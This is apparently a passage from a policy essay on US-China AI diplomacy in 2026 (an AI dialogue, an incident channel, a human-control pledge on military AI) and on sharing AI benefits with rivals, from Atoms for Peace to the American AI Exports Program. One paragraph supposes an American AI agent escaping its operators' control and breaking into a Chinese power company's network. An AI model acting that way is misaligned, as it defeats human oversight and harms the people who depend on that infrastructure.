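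China's first written account of the summit, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), covered trade, Taiwan, Iran and student exchanges but not AI. Four days later, a ministry spokesman confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but Beijing did not confirm that timing either.

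### The dialogue and incident channel, September 2026

Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the clearest written commitments of the year. A White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China included the same two items in its list of eight results (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026).

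The texts differ in small ways. According to the White House, the two sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the English version of China's list calls it AI throughout. The White House promised the next meeting by November, and China promised it in November.

Neither government explained what would count as an incident or what each would tell the other. Suppose an American AI agent escapes its operators' control and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Washington could use the channel to say that it had not ordered an attack and to help stop the agent. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe this, because a government caught spying could say the same thing. Washington would also have to admit that an American company had lost control of a powerful system. Regular reports of minor incidents through the channel would give each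 side some practice in judging the other's honesty before a serious incident.

Past experience suggests that a communication channel may fail when it is most needed. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication but had not yet signed it. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, nevertheless saw an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

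### The Shenzhen talks, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about AI safety and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

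The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering only "major" military actions. A rule for any military decision would cover a drone choosing its target, while a rule for major actions might cover only the order to start a war.

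Bessent announced this agreement in a television interview. Xi's remark about human control could cover weapons, so the Chinese account is consistent with Bessent's, but it does not confirm that China accepted a military rule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, had suggested a more gradual approach in May. He proposed adding detail to the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons and extending it to Britain, France and Russia. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so governments would have to agree on which uses were unacceptable. This would be slower than announcing a rule for all military AI, but officials would understand much better what they had promised.

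Washington tightened controls on Chinese access to chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement, and that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the agreement in writing.

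## Sharing the benefits with outsiders

Besides reassuring outsiders, the coalition can try to make its lead attractive to them by sharing part of what AI produces. This is the "carrot" in Amodei's plan, and adversaries would get a share only once they agreed to stop competing with democracies. In a 2024 essay, he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and he has since recalled the hopes he expressed there for economic development and global peace.

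### What outsiders could receive

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists three things that a leading country could share: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. The leader could also offer products that AI helped to create and a say in how it uses its systems, both of which matter to a rival.

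| What outsiders receive | Can the leader take it back? | What changes for a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Finished products, such as medicines | It can stop deliveries, but not erase a published formula | Its people live better, but it is no safer |
| Access to models over the internet | Yes, at once | Its economy gains but depends more on the leader |
| Compute on the rival's own territory | It can withhold repairs and replacements, but not recall the chips | It can train its own models and may catch up |
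| Money | It can stop future payments | Losing the race costs less |
| Control over decisions | Only by openly breaking the arrangement | It can block uses of AI that threaten it |

Access is the easiest of these to withdraw. In June 2026, foreign users lost access to Anthropic's newest models under a US government order. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways of getting round the models' safeguards. The government never published the order, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely basis is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

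Promising a rival money can keep it out of a race, but sharing technology with it can draw it in. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the rival, losing is worth nothing, and racing costs 15. If the rival has a 20% chance of winning, racing is worth 5. A promise of 10 for staying out is then enough to stop it, provided it thinks the leader is more than 50% likely to pay. But if the leader shares technology that raises the rival's chance of winning to 40%, racing is worth 25, and the same promise is no longer enough. Dennis and colleagues give a similar warning, drawing on the model by Stafford and colleagues.

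### Why wealth may not be enough

In the example above, the worst outcome for the laggard is getting nothing, but a government that expects a coalition victory to end its rule could lose what it already has. Suppose it values governing its country at 100 and sees a 90% chance of staying in power if it keeps competing, but only a 50% chance if it accepts the offer and becomes dependent on the coalition. Competing is then worth 90, while accepting is worth only 75 even if the benefits raise the value of governing to 150.

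The coalition could raise its offer until governing was worth more than 180, which might take an enormous amount of money. Or it could leave the benefits at 150 and persuade the government that its chance of survival under the deal was above 60%. A modest improvement in security can therefore make the deal as attractive as a large increase in wealth would.

Libya's experience gives insecure rulers a reason to distrust offers of benefits in return for disarmament. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and Western governments lifted sanctions. In 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been meant to prepare Libya for invasion. That is probably unfair, since NATO was responding to an uprising that nobody had foreseen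 in 2003, and Gaddafi had been far from building a bomb. If so, even a sincere offer did not protect him when circumstances changed.

Amodei's condition makes the problem worse because "give up competing" could mean anything from ending a military build-up to closing frontier laboratories. A cautious Chinese official would have to plan for the harshest version, in which China abandons the industry that keeps it independent and relies on the coalition to keep supplying the benefits. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that some people in American and allied circles privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". An official who had heard such remarks could easily read the condition as a demand for surrender.

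Wealth still matters. The Communist Party's hold on power rests partly on rising living standards, so a China that fell far behind economically might also become less stable. A rival can more easily accept narrow offers that don't affect its own capacity. The United States already shares data on objects in space with China to prevent satellite collisions, which would harm both countries. Early warning of pandemics could work in the same way.

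Dennis and colleagues also consider whether an extremely dominant United States could share some benefits with competitors, under restrictions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to be politically harder and riskier than sharing with other countries. The difficulty for a rival is that the sharing would begin when the rival had the least power to insist on it.

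### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Governments with nuclear programmes would contribute uranium and other nuclear material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the proposal did not require the Soviet Union to give up its weapons programme. But it favoured the United States. Eisenhower noted in his diary that his country could contribute two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

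Soviet leaders kept competing. In 1954 the foreign minister, Molotov, correctly objected that civilian reactors would produce material for bombs. In 1955 Moscow adopted the same method of winning friends and began offering nuclear help to its own allies. In 1957 it became a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which it could join because membership required little of it.

The shared stockpile never became important. The United States instead signed agreements with dozens of countries and supplied research reactors, enriched uranium and training. Recipients promised to use them peacefully, and most accepted inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests on a similar exchange, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and keep a right to civilian technology. Nearly every country has joined it. Atoms for Peace was fairly successful at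 building an inspection system and drawing in countries without the bomb.

Sharing civilian nuclear technology also spread the ability to make weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and American institutions trained many Indian nuclear scientists. India had promised peaceful use, but the reactor was not subject to international inspection. India used the reactor to make plutonium for a nuclear device, which it tested in 1974 and described as peaceful. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept the reactor and the knowledge.

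Soviet aid to China had a similar result. Moscow promised in 1957 to give China a sample atomic bomb, refused in June 1959 to deliver it, and withdrew its experts the next year. China named its own bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal, and tested a bomb in 1964. China had already benefited from the aid, and losing it gave Chinese leaders a lasting reason to distrust a stronger partner's promises.

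An AI programme of this kind would face the same choice about how much capacity to transfer. A laboratory that can run powerful models on its own chips can use them to design medicines, but perhaps also pathogens or cyberattacks. If the coalition supplies AI only through its own servers, it can watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous customer, which nobody could do with a reactor already built in India. But this control also makes the customer dependent on the coalition, so an offer that is safer for the coalition will often reassure a rival less.

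### Proposals for sharing AI

Dennis and colleagues describe an AI version of Atoms for Peace, in which countries would form an alliance committed to developing AI safely and keeping the riskiest models away from non-members. Members would receive benefits as a reward for joining. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a related scheme in which states would have to earn a certificate, and certified states would restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

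Such schemes also exclude countries, but they require safety, whereas Amodei's condition forbids competition. China could meet a safety standard and keep competing, provided that it trusted whoever judged compliance. Meeting Amodei's condition would mean accepting a permanently weaker position.

Earlier proposals would have created new institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would pool members' resources, acquire or develop AI systems, and supply them to people the market serves badly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed giving member states influence over the development of advanced AI as well as a share of the benefits. Membership would address a rival's fear most directly, because the rival's officials would help decide what the system was for. But under the proposal, security checks might still limit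 who could take part, and a coalition would probably apply the strictest checks to Chinese and Russian scientists.

More recent work looks more closely at how benefits would spread without a grand agreement. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish benefits that spread through the market from deliberate transfers such as the Windfall Clause, under which a company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if AI makes them enormous. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) considers partnerships, new institutions and redistribution alongside markets. GovAI's report recommends starting with low-risk measures, such as paying for digital infrastructure in poorer countries, while governments discuss more ambitious ones.

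The report also explains that sharing can leave a country worse off. A government that plans its economy around promised AI and then loses it may be more vulnerable than if it had never received any. Conditions on access can also harm a country, for example if the supplier forbids it to develop competing models or requires it to use one company's cloud. Dennis and colleagues therefore want ways to hold suppliers to their commitments, though this is hardest when the supplier is a great power.

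No coalition government or leading AI company has publicly made a binding pledge to share AI's gains with China or Russia. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, and Google DeepMind says it wants AI to benefit everyone, but a foreign government could not enforce either statement. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their chatbots in China or Russia. A windfall clause could be an enforceable contract, but a rival state would have to trust the courts of the company's home country to make it pay.

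### American AI packages

By late 2026 the coalition's main offer was a sales programme. The American AI Exports Program carries out a July 2025 order from President Trump, and its stated aims include reducing "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". Companies form groups that can supply everything a customer needs, from chips and data systems to models, security and applications. American officials then offer foreign buyers a menu of these packages.

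International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the terms:

- American content should normally make up at least 51% of the value of the hardware.
- Americans should normally own at least 51% of any company that owns a model in the package. An American company can instead adapt and support an open-weight model from abroad, but not from a "country of concern", a category that includes China and Russia.
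- No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a country of concern.
- In exceptional cases, a foreign company may be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, but only in a package for its own country.

The last of these gives a buyer some chance to build up its own industry. The others mainly secure a market for American companies and keep Chinese ones out.

Companies had submitted 78 applications to the US AI export programme by mid-July, three times as many as officials had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, called the programme part of a race that America had to win. Stan's *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (2026) reported in November that the administration planned to name more than two dozen companies "national champions" to help them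 sell abroad. The administration then chose 33 packages, and companies could apply from 30 November to pursue particular foreign deals, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

Customers buy these packages or rent computing from the companies that run them, and the programme does not promise anything for free. The government gives the chosen sellers priority for federal financing, which may include loans, guarantees or insurance, but does not promise them financing or export licences. A buyer might therefore get a loan to pay for an American product.

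*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that Washington should use the programme for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. This matters for the coalition's plan because a sale that would have happened without the coalition gives the buyer no extra reason to support it.

The largest recent deal also leaves American companies operating much of the capacity. On 23 November the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars. Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate there. The deal sets rules on physical and remote access and requires checks on customers. By comparison, in 2024 the State Department pledged $100 million through a partnership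 to help developing countries build skills and gain access to AI, which is at most about 1% of the value of the chips for Qatar.

### Why undecided countries may accept

Qatar's decision was much easier than China's would be. Its government does not expect to fall if the coalition wins, and it had no frontier laboratory to give up. In the earlier example, if accepting lowers a government's chance of staying in power only from 90% to 88%, benefits that make governing about 3% more valuable are enough to justify accepting. Most undecided countries are in roughly this position. They will never win a race to superintelligence, so they mainly want to know what AI will cost, whether the supply will last and what the supplier will ask for in return.

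Reliability is the coalition's weak point with these countries. An article in Just Security argues that unpredictable American export controls are leading India to hedge against depending heavily on American technology. Washington has also attached penalties to its offer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November chip rule, warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

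The rule's licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. Malaysians would get more access to AI, but a foreign supplier would still control it. A government that cares mostly about growth may accept that, but one that wants its own AI industry has a reason to keep talking to Beijing.
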